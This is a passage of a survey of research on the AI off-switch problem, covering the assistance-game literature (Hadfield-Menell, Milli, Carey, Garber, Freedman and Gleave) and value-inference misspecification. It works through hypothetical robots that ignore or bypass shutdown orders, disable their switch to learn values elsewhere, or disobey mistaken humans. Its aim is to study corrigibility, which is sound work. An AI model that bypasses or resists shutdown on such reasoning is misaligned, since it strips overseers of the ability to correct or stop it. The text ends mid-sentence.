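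In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a rational human who answers in this way looks boundedly rational to the robot. If the robot is also certain of her utility, it never defers to her. They argue that this is a flaw in how companies train language models, since the people who compare pairs of answers usually have to pick one. If the human may say that two options are incomparable, and the robot learns several utility functions instead of one, deferring to a rational human is again never worse on every count than acting or doing nothing. This is weaker than the original theorem, because when no option is better on every count, the robot has no reason to prefer deferring.

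### Should a machine overrule a mistaken human?

A natural reply to Neth is that a machine shouldn't defer to someone who is probably wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about the toddler, and Milli and colleagues make it about people who give irrational orders. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if a powerful system running a city's electrical grid deferred to one person's decision to shut it down, many people might suffer or die. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes a bystander who drags someone off a train they boarded by mistake, and counts this as help because it serves the plans the passenger values most. But it says such cases are rare and doesn't recommend designing AI systems to behave like the bystander.

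Neth accepts that Rob is being rational when it refuses to defer. If Rob has good reason to be confident in the hotel and Alice refuses, the most likely explanation may well be that she has made a mistake. But Neth replies that this reasoning is only as reliable as Rob's prior. Once the human can make mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over what people want. The off-switch game was attractive because designers can't write down what people want, and a robot that always defers doesn't need them to. Writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

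Suppose the correct range for Alice is −40 to 60, but Rob's designers give it a range of −10 to 90. If Alice never makes mistakes, the designers' error does no harm, because Rob still asks, which is worth 18 on average. If she answers wrongly 2 percent of the time, asking is worth 17.5 on average, and a Rob with the correct range would still ask. The Rob with the wrong range books without asking, which is really worth only 10 on average.

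Thorstad, who calls the Berkeley approach a standard solution to the shutdown problem, is more optimistic about emergencies. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how strongly they object. This would help if people rarely objected emphatically by mistake, but no objection could convince a robot that catastrophe was likely if its prior ruled catastrophe out.

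Neth thinks the exceptions would matter even if machines deferred in almost every case. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubts that it will get an accurate answer, it goes ahead without asking. Neth also sees no reason to assume that exceptions would be rare, given how often people misstate what they want.

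Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that a machine will be safe. Strong assumptions, such as perfect updating and perfect access to people's preferences, make it possible to prove that machines defer, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more machines, but much less can be proved from them. He allows that some set of assumptions may be strong enough to prove safety and still hold for real machines, but thinks too little is known about future machines to say.

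Benavoli and colleagues propose a machine whose obedience doesn't depend on its estimate of the human's reliability. It ranks its options first by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and uses their value for its task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for complying wouldn't be enough, because a machine with enough tasks left to do could gain more by carrying on. They would build this ranking in because a machine might not learn it reliably from examples of people's preferences. The machine would obey mistaken instructions too, so they say its surroundings must be able to handle its stopping, as a pilot can when an autopilot disengages.

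## When the human and the machine know different things

A human's decision about the off switch can also be misleading because she lacks information. In the hotel example, Alice knows everything Rob knows, but a real assistant may know things its user doesn't. The user can then reason perfectly from what she knows and still refuse a good proposal or approve a bad one. Garber and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, built the partially observable off-switch game to study this situation. The human in their game never makes mistakes in reasoning, and the robot has exactly the same goal as she does.

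### The model

Chance first selects a state, which can include facts about the world and about what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the possible states. Each then makes an observation, which may reveal all, part or none of the state. The robot then has its usual three moves. If it waits, the human uses her own observation to decide whether to let it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. By contrast, only the human has private information in the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues.

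A policy is a rule that assigns a move to each observation. Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, the combinations of a robot policy and a human policy with the highest expected payoff. This assumes a lot of coordination, because each player has to know the other's policy, and the human can draw conclusions from the robot's decision to ask. The model also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round, and that there are finitely many states and observations. Nayebi later extended the model to many rounds.

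### Deleting files

In the File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Suppose the person is Alice and the assistant is Rob. Alice's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Rob has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only Rob knows which it is. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

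| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If Rob always asks, Alice can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 she expects the average of 3 and −5, which is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects the average of −1 and 5, which is 2, so she approves. Always asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Rob could instead run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. Alice would make the same decisions as before. Legacy code would be worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average, and modern code (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, because Alice would stop it if she had version 1.0. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The extra 0.75 comes from the one case in four where Alice has version 1.0 and Rob has legacy code, because the code works but Alice would have refused it.

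Alice refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. When the code is legacy, the covariance of approval and value is −1, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, while acting is worth 1. In the earlier models, only an irrational human was more likely to approve worse actions. Here Alice does so even though each of her decisions is correct given what she can see.

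Rob doesn't know whether running legacy code would be good or bad, and Alice is rational. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game, that would have been enough to make Rob defer, but in that game Alice knew everything Rob knew.

### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues prove a more general version of the 2017 result, in which neither player has to know the whole state. They call a player's observation redundant if someone who already had the other player's observation could learn nothing more about the state from it. If Rob's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which Rob always defers, and if Alice's is redundant, there is one in which Rob never defers.

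The theorem proves that such a pair exists, but other optimal pairs may differ. For example, if Rob can tell that an action is certain to be good, acting and asking are equally good. The robot's observation is redundant in the original off-switch game, but neither the human's nor the robot's is redundant in the File Deletion Game.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that Rob does not always defer more when Alice learns more or when Rob learns less, although better information never lowers the best joint payoff. They count one arrangement of observations as more informative than another if adding noise to it can produce the other. The noise must affect each player's observation separately, though a shared random event, such as a coin toss, may determine how much noise each player gets. Using a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, they prove that one arrangement's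 best joint payoff is at least as high as another's in every such game if and only if it is more informative in this sense.

The noise does need to be separate. Suppose two coins are flipped, Alice sees one and Rob sees the other, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Their best joint payoff is 0.75 on average. If Alice instead learns only whether the coins differ, and Rob learns nothing, the best average payoff rises to 1. The pair has less information in total, but Alice now has what she needed to know about Rob's coin.

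A variant of the File Deletion Game shows how a better-informed human can get less deference. There are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, and only Rob sees the type:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If Alice sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves only on version 2.0. Rob always asks, and the payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, she also approves on version 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average. This raises the value of asking about type B from 1 to 2 but lowers the value of asking about type A from 1 to 1/3. Alice now approves type A on version 1.1, where it does harm, and still refuses it on version 1.0, where it would help. Running type A without asking is worth 2/3, so Rob stops asking about it. The joint payoff rises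 to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if Rob kept asking about everything.

In another example, a less-informed robot asks less often. Rob can fix the bugs in Alice's code, at the risk of adding new ones, or ask her first. If Alice is a novice, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. All six cases are equally likely, and only Alice knows her own skill. If Rob can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some and goes ahead when there are many. If Rob can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases, because that is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.75 for asking. Rob then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

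In both examples, a change in information changes the sets of cases in which the players can arrange to act. They choose the best available set, which may require the machine to ask the human more often or less often.

### Letting them talk

An obvious remedy is for Rob to tell Alice what it has seen. Garber and colleagues add a round in which both players send messages at the same time, without penalty, before Rob moves. A larger choice of messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones. If Rob has a distinct message for each observation it could make, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers.

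In the File Deletion Game, Rob needs only two messages, one for legacy code and one for modern code. He tells Alice which kind it is and then asks whether to run it. She runs it only when it will work, for a payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But if Alice can tell Rob which version she has, he can make the same decisions without asking and get the same payoff. Full communication from the robot makes full deference one of the best policies, though perhaps not the only one. If answering Rob's question took Alice more effort than reporting her version, Rob would do best not to ask.

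Limited communication can make Rob defer less than no communication at all. In a version of Garber and colleagues' example with round numbers, Rob takes a reading, which is X, Y or Z with probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 percent. Alice knows which of four equally likely jobs she needs done. Going ahead is worth:

| | Reading X | Reading Y | Reading Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| Job 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
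| Job 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| Job 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If Rob can't send messages, its best policy is always to ask. Alice approves only job 4, and the payoff is 7.5. With two messages, Rob does best to distinguish X from Y, since confusing them can lose 40. It then asks about X and Y but acts on Z without asking, for a payoff of 9.875. If it asked about Z too, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the payoff would be 9.75. With three messages, Rob reports every reading and always asks, for 10.375. (The printed example gives the equivalent of 2, not 3, for reading Z on job 3, which leaves the two policies tied when Rob has two messages.) By making X and Y rarer, Garber and colleagues get a robot that goes from always asking to almost never asking when it gains a second message.

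Messages from the human can have the opposite effect. In another of their games, Rob asks in two fifths of cases when Alice can send either of two messages, but in only one fifth when she loses the ability to send one of them.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like these arise in practice. An assistant that can write could resolve the File Deletion Game by telling the human "this is legacy code". Such a message is a less convincing remedy when the machine has read millions of lines of code or sensor data, because the human also has to understand what it reports.

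### When a question doesn't work as a warning

Alice can learn something from the fact that Rob asks her a question. In the best policy pair for the File Deletion Game, Rob asks only about modern code, so when it asks, she can infer that its code is modern. But people may not draw such inferences, and the best joint policy can be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They therefore also consider a human who ignores what a question implies, and find that better information can still reduce deference.

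Better information can even make this human worse off. In one game, the payoff is 1/3 if she can tell three situations apart and 1/2 if she can recognize only the worst of them, so a robot acting in her interest would prefer her to know less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when she plays optimally rather than missing hints.

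*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses a warehouse example to show how a missed warning can cause harm. A robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab will probably bring down the stack. The operator can't see this, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects her approval goes ahead without asking. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would warn her and she would stop the grab. The question wouldn't warn her if the robot asked about every grab.

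Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also switch itself off, it might avoid the accident without the operator's help. It assigns a 50 percent chance to the operator being someone who wouldn't mind the hazard, so it would do better to stay off unless such a person valued the risky grab at more than 840. The operator may also learn from experience, since 90 percent of hazardous grabs drop something and safe ones never do, but only after at least one accident.

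### If the goal really is shared

Garber and colleagues show that the Berkeley guarantee can fail even when the robot's goal is unchanged and the human has no faults. To restore it, a designer has to make sure that the human knows everything the robot knows that is relevant to the decision, or that the robot can tell her.

The result also matters for MIRI's concern about very capable machines. Garber and colleagues point out that such machines might observe more than people do, because they compute faster and have more sensors. If a machine saw everything its operator saw, including whatever reveals her preferences, it could get the best result without ever deferring to her. An agent with MIRI's utility indifference would still shut down for an ill-informed operator, but it would have no reason to tell her what it has seen.

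One could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because Alice gets 1.75 instead of 1 when Rob runs legacy code without asking, and she would choose that policy in advance if she could. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves a version of this reply for repeated interactions. It assumes that a single function tracks both players' interests, so that when either player alone changes policy, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's expected payoff. If deferring also carries a penalty for the machine, extra autonomy that benefits the machine can't make the human worse off. The paper treats these conditions as specifications that a designer has to meet.

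Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff the players maximize may not include everything the human cares about. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 also wipes Alice's backups, which makes it worth −11 to her, but Rob's payoff function leaves out the backups and still assigns −1. Rob follows the same policy as before, which is worth (3 − 11 + 5) / 4 = −0.75 to Alice. If Rob always asked, she would refuse on both versions and get 0.

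A Rob that shares Alice's goal and a Rob whose goal leaves out her backups both run legacy code without asking, so she can't tell from the policy which one she has. She can welcome being bypassed if she knows that Rob's goal is hers. But if she wants an off switch because she isn't sure, the higher payoff shouldn't reassure her, because the calculation assumes that Rob shares her goal.

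## When the machine's model of human values is wrong

The theorems about deference assume that the robot starts with an accurate prior over what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, three of the off-switch paper's four authors, dropped this assumption in work with Smitha Milli, also from 2017. They first worked out what a robot with an accurate model gains by sometimes disobeying, then gave the robot an inaccurate model.

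### What a robot gains by disobeying

In their repeated game, where the robot can overrule the human's orders, every action has features, such as a hotel's price, comfort and noise. The human gives each feature a weight, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. Only she knows the weights, so the robot has to estimate them from her orders. She is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Nothing the robot does in one round affects the next.

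Suppose Alice orders the best hotel 80 percent of the time, and each mistake lowers the value of the booking by 10. If Rob follows every order, it loses an average of 2 per booking, however long it works for her. If Rob has learned her weights, it loses nothing, but only because it ignores the mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on the average of its posterior over the weights, and that its expected reward is never lower than an obedient robot's. As it learns, it comes to follow an order only when no better one is available. If the human makes more mistakes, the robot has more to gain in the end, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence.

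Exact updating takes a lot of computation, so the simulated robot used a simpler method, maximum likelihood. It ignored its prior and picked the weights that made the human's orders most probable. At the start, this robot is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights, because it follows the first order if any of them would.

A robot that ignores its prior is also less affected by a wrong estimate of β, the human's tendency to make errors. Suppose Rob's prior gives an 80 percent chance that Alice prefers the beach hotel to the quiet one, and she orders the quiet one. If Rob estimates that she errs 10 percent of the time, it compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the beach hotel with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the quiet one, and obeys. If it estimates 30 percent, the figures are 0.24 and 0.14, and it books the beach hotel. A robot that ignores its prior obeys in both cases.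 More generally, a wrong β multiplies all of that robot's estimated weights by the same number, which leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged.

### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions, ten features and a β of 2. They drew the weights and features at random from bell curves, then gave the robot a list of features that was too long or too short. With superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, and it still outperformed a robot that followed every order because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the robot that followed every order, a loss they call "rebellion regret."

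Missing features can make a robot disobedient. Suppose Rob rates hotels only by size and must choose between a small, a medium and a large one. If Alice likes big hotels, the large one is best, and if she likes small hotels, the small one is. Whatever her preference about size, the medium hotel is never the single best choice. If Alice orders it because it is near her mother's house, Rob will treat the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. If Rob also considered location, it could make sense of the order.

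This suggested a way for a robot to notice that its model is too simple. It obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to take the ordered action. If the check fails too often, the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates. A robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were missing.

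The check should work best on models that leave out many features. With one feature and ten actions, a robot can explain orders for only two of the actions, the highest and the lowest on that feature. With ten features and ten randomly drawn actions, it can find weights that make any one of the actions best. It can also do this with nine features, so a robot that lacks only one of the ten would pass the check.

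Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until the robots' models of human values are better.

### A sign error

Ryan Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, argued that some errors in a robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written in 2017 and revised for a conference in 2018, adapts Milli and colleagues' game so that the robot's reward function may contain a programming error.

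Rob can do a safe job, which is worth 1 to Alice, or a risky job, which is worth 2 − 52θ. θ (theta) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50 to her. Only Alice knows θ. She orders one of the jobs, and Rob decides whether to comply. He assumes that she gives the right order more than 99 percent of the time.

Rob has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, and Rob values the risky job at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Rob doesn't know that its function might be wrong. Under the faulty function the risky job is always better, so if Alice orders the safe one, Rob concludes that she has made a mistake and does the risky job anyway.

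There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent chance that the function is faulty and the risky job is harmful. These cases contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the game's expected value. Alice can't get more than 2 in any other case, so the expected value is negative whatever she does. If she always gives the right order, it is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Carey then lets Alice order a shutdown, worth 0, after Rob has started the risky job. This doesn't help, because a faulty Rob compares 0 with 2 or 54 and ignores her. Alice does better if Rob is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. She can then order the safe job, and order a shutdown if Rob starts the risky one. She gets 1 from a working Rob and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could raise this to 1.45 by ordering the risky job when she knows it is harmless.

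But the hard-coded rule works only if Alice gets the chance to give the order. Carey adds another route to the risky job that bypasses the point where she can order a shutdown. A faulty Rob takes this route because she might order a shutdown by mistake, and the expected value of the game is negative again. A working Rob that has heard her order the risky job would rather keep the shutdown order available, because her first order might have been a mistake. So in this game, the Berkeley argument works only for the robot with the correct function.

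### Patches that bring back MIRI's difficulties

A designer could try changing Rob's reward for shutting down so that it no longer avoids the shutdown order. Carey tries a reward of 100, which is more than Rob could get from either job under either function. Rob then shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and Alice gets nothing in either case.

A simple version of utility indifference gives Rob as much utility for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. Its behavior then depends on trivial differences. If bypassing the shutdown order lowers Rob's utility by 0.01, a faulty Rob doesn't bypass it, and Alice can get 0.9 again. If bypassing the order raises Rob's utility by 0.01, perhaps because Rob can reuse the button's parts, a faulty Rob bypasses it, and Alice may lose 50.

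| Version of the game | What a faulty Rob does | Best Alice can expect |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown order | Does the risky job | Below 0 |
| Shutdown order, Rob decides | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| Rob hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but Rob can bypass the order | Bypasses it | Below 0 |
| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working Rob | 0 |
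| Indifference, bypassing costs 0.01 | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| Indifference, bypassing earns 0.01 | Bypasses the order | Below 0 |

Keeping Rob exactly indifferent at every step isn't a solution either, because the theory would then leave Rob's choice undefined. Carey considers letting the human break ties. But Rob would then have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

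Between them, these robots violate four of MIRI's five desiderata. They ignore a shutdown order, act to prevent one, or shut themselves down for the reward. Carey points out that bypassing the order could also represent a machine removing the part of itself that carries out shutdowns. The indifferent robot therefore has no reliable incentive to preserve that part in the systems it builds, which is the fourth violation.

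The numbers are invented, and some of the conclusions depend on them. If the chance of a sign error were 1 percent instead of 10, the original game would be worth about 1.2 to Alice, and she might reasonably switch Rob on. But a faulty Rob would still ignore her orders, because its obedience depends on its reward function, not on how likely the error was. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate (how much less later rewards count) could cause similar failures.

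These examples don't contradict the Berkeley theorems, which assume that the robot's posterior is correct. In a comment on a later forum post, Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, wrote that as far as he knew, the Berkeley group had never believed that assistance games solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. He added that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others.

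### An error that the check can't detect

Carey also describes an error that would pass Milli and colleagues' check. Suppose Alice repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, but Rob's software has a single label for both. During the initial period, she orders the better action every time. Rob records each order under that label, as it would have predicted, so its model appears perfect. When Rob starts acting for itself, it selects the same label, and its software always carries out the worse action.

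If shutting down is the better action and carrying on is the worse one, Rob will ignore every shutdown order without noticing that it is doing so. Milli and colleagues designed the check to detect missing features. It compares Alice's orders with Rob's predictions as Rob represents them, so it can't reveal an error in the representation itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* concludes more broadly that a system that handles only some kinds of error will be incorrigible with respect to the rest.

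### Changing the rules slightly

A robot can also fail to obey because its situation differs from the game it was designed for. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), the post Gleave was commenting on, changes three rules of the off-switch game, one at a time.

In one version of the game, there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, and the robot, Rob, can decide whether to obey a shutdown order. Suppose each action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. Rob proposes the first action, and Alice tells it to shut down. Rob correctly concludes that the first action is harmful, but it has learned nothing about the second and has 99 rounds left. If it stays on and proposes the second action, Alice has a 50 percent chance of approving, in which case Rob can earn 1 in each remaining round. Staying on is therefore worth 49.5 on average, compared with 0 for shutting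 down, so Rob ignores the order and waits for the next round.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking the robot to shut down. A rational human will say "wait" whenever another action might be worth proposing. A shutdown order then implies that none of the robot's actions is any good, so the robot has no reason to resist. But the fix works only if the robot is right about how the human uses "wait" and "off". If Alice says "off" when she means "wait", or Rob thinks she does, the problem returns.

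The second change concerns human error. In a longer game, the human may have to judge a plan with many steps, which is harder than judging a single action, so a robot will have more reason to doubt her answers. She could approve only plans that require the robot to consult her before each small step. But one commenter on the post doubts that small steps are safe to judge one at a time, giving the example of approving each bit a machine sends over the internet. Someone who doesn't understand what the whole message will do can't tell whether the next bit is harmful.

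The third change is to treat taking up the human's time as a drawback. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. He wouldn't want one that was corrigible in the strict sense of always asking first.

Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their robots, when they ignore a shutdown order, usually pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They suggest that researchers treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and try to define a region of safe enough behavior. That seems right for robots that interpret a refusal correctly, but Carey's faulty robot misinterprets the human's refusal and so carries out the action she rejected.

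### Inferring values from choices

The error can also be in the robot's model of how people choose, rather than in its list of features, its reward function or its understanding of the rules. Inferring a reward function from behavior, called inverse reinforcement learning, requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that people choose optimally or are noisily rational. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University studied what happens when this assumption is wrong.

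Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a method that assumes people choose optimally has no guarantee if they depart from optimality in any way. A method that assumes noisy rationality is safer. It correctly identifies the best behavior for anyone who, in every situation, chooses the best option most often but sometimes chooses each of the others. It also ranks all possible policies correctly if its only mistake is in β, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for their maximum likelihood robot.

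Under either assumption, a small mistake about the person's discount rate or about how actions affect the world can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct result. The 2024 paper measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small either kind of mistake is, the distance can be at least 0.5.

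Suppose Alice values money a year from now at 95 percent of money today, so she doesn't care whether she gets $95,000 now or $100,000 in a year. Rob assumes her rate is 96 percent, which would make the later payment worth $96,000. To explain why she doesn't prefer to wait, Rob infers that she dislikes something about waiting, by an amount worth $1,000. She has no such dislike, but in Rob's model it outweighs any real preference of hers worth less than $1,000. The error grows with the sums involved. Skalse and Abate note that researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so assuming an error of only one percentage point is optimistic.

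They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behavior can produce an inferred function almost as wrong as the scale allows. This happens most easily when a person only slightly prefers one option to another. If Alice has a β of 10 and prefers one hotel to another by 0.1, she chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, compared with 49.75 percent if her preference were reversed. Rob would need to see tens of thousands of choices to tell which hotel she prefers, and a slight flaw in its model of her could lead it to infer the opposite preference.

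In that example the mistake lowers the value of a booking by only 0.1, but it counts as a complete reversal on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale ignores how much is at stake. Their results also concern the worst case, so a single pair of badly confused reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee of accurate inference. The results don't show how often inference fails. Skalse and Abate still regard the results as a serious challenge to learning people's preferences this way, since no model of human behavior will ever be error-free. They recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully and combining them with other sources of data.

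More recent work examines specific ways the usual assumptions are false. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people often choose things for what they lead to. Standard methods can mistake this anticipated value for immediate reward. If Alice saves money to travel, Rob may infer that she values savings for their own sake and never book her a trip.

People may also still be learning what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that an observer can't in general recover such a person's full preferences, even if she eventually learns to choose well, because her choices may not show how she ranks the options she rejects. Assuming she is noisily rational restores some guarantees. But to fit that assumption perfectly, she would have to know exactly how good every option was, and someone who is still learning doesn't.

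A robot that interprets people too literally can be impossible to correct in time, even if the right goal is among its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the person can place a block on top or at the side. Either move works if she wants an L, but the other shape requires a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone and chooses at random between equally good moves.

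Let b be the robot's initial probability for the other shape. If she places the block at the side, Bayes' rule raises this to 2b / (1 + b), because the move is twice as likely if she wants the other shape. With b at 0.3, this is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46, so the L is still more probable and the robot completes one. If she places the block on top, it also completes an L. If the robot's initial probability for the L is above two thirds, she can't stop it from building the wrong shape.

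Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats a person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted an L could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the other shape. Other researchers worry that such a robot depends more heavily on a correct model of the person, who may not intend to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

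### Would a broader prior help?

One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* mentions standard statistical remedies for a wrong model, including giving the machine many models to consider. Using many models would work in Carey's game. Suppose a faulty Rob gave a small probability to its reward function having the wrong sign. When Alice ordered the safe job, Rob would infer that either the sign was wrong and the risky job was harmful, or she had made a slip. If Rob thinks she picks a job at random 1 percent of the time and otherwise gives the right order, a prior probability of about 0.5 percent for the wrong sign is enough to make it obey.

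Milli and colleagues' simulations also support the reply, since extra features in the robot's model did little harm, while missing ones could do a lot. Gleave makes a similar point with ice cream. A robot that is convinced Alice loves vanilla won't believe her when she asks for chocolate, and may decide that she is embarrassed about her plain tastes, whereas a less certain robot might listen to her.

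Carey replies that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Even if the designers could list 50 possible errors, each either present or absent, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations to consider. The designers would have to use approximations and shortcuts, which would need to be free of bugs and let the machine learn whatever turned out to matter in every future situation where its values might be wrong. Carey concludes that the Berkeley theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

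Broader priors have other drawbacks. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the worst confusions by considering fewer reward functions, not more. They warn that the set must still include the true function, but a designer who doesn't know the true function can't be sure that it does. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty only about which utility function a person has. If some human values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, that person may not have one, and adding more utility functions to the prior won't cover that possibility.

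*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* has two authors, one of whom thinks errors in models of people can't be eliminated without simulating whole human minds. That author would rather build systems that tolerate such errors, perhaps by using several models of human behavior at once. Benavoli and colleagues ask whether designers could use what they know about people to choose priors that favor deference, and leave the question to future work. Such a prior might make the machine less useful, as extra uncertainty does, but it could protect people from errors the designers hadn't foreseen.

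### A small shutdown module

Any shutdown button depends on some part of the system working correctly, but Carey proposes to rely on much less than the entire prior, the reward function and the way the machine classifies its actions. He suggests a module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the machine does. It would be simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, ideally with a proof that the code does what it should.

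The module wouldn't be enough on its own, as the hard-coded robot that bypassed the shutdown order shows. Carey therefore adds that the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Both conditions should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of available actions is wrong. They are close to what Soares and colleagues had asked for. Verifying the module's code wouldn't show that the machine meets them, because they concern the rest of the machine.

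Nayebi's separate safety scores, which override the machine's task, serve a similar purpose. But a machine that confused two actions, as in Carey's example, could also misjudge what counts as deference. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a machine that met his conditions within an assistance game, but he did not construct one.

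## Whether a machine that can learn values by other means still defers

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation in their conclusion. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether its plan is better than doing nothing.

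Suppose Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, could learn exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice by reading her old travel diaries. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her. Asking her is worth 18 if she never makes mistakes, and so is disabling the switch, reading the diaries and booking only if she would like the hotel. If she answers wrongly 2 percent of the time, asking is worth only 17.5, so Rob bypasses her. Rob starts out just as uncertain about her tastes, but it can now resolve the uncertainty without her decision.

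### A sixth option

MIRI's researchers made a more general version of this argument about very capable machines. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with the case for relying on uncertainty. In its example, an AI assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, being the right one. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that, whichever function is right, people left to themselves would pursue goals that score fairly well under it.

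The AI starts optimizing mostly for U1, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at 50 percent each. It can now:

1. carry on optimizing U1;
2. switch to U2;
3. switch to U3;
4. optimize the average of U2 and U3;
5. shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Shutting down beats optimizing the average if:

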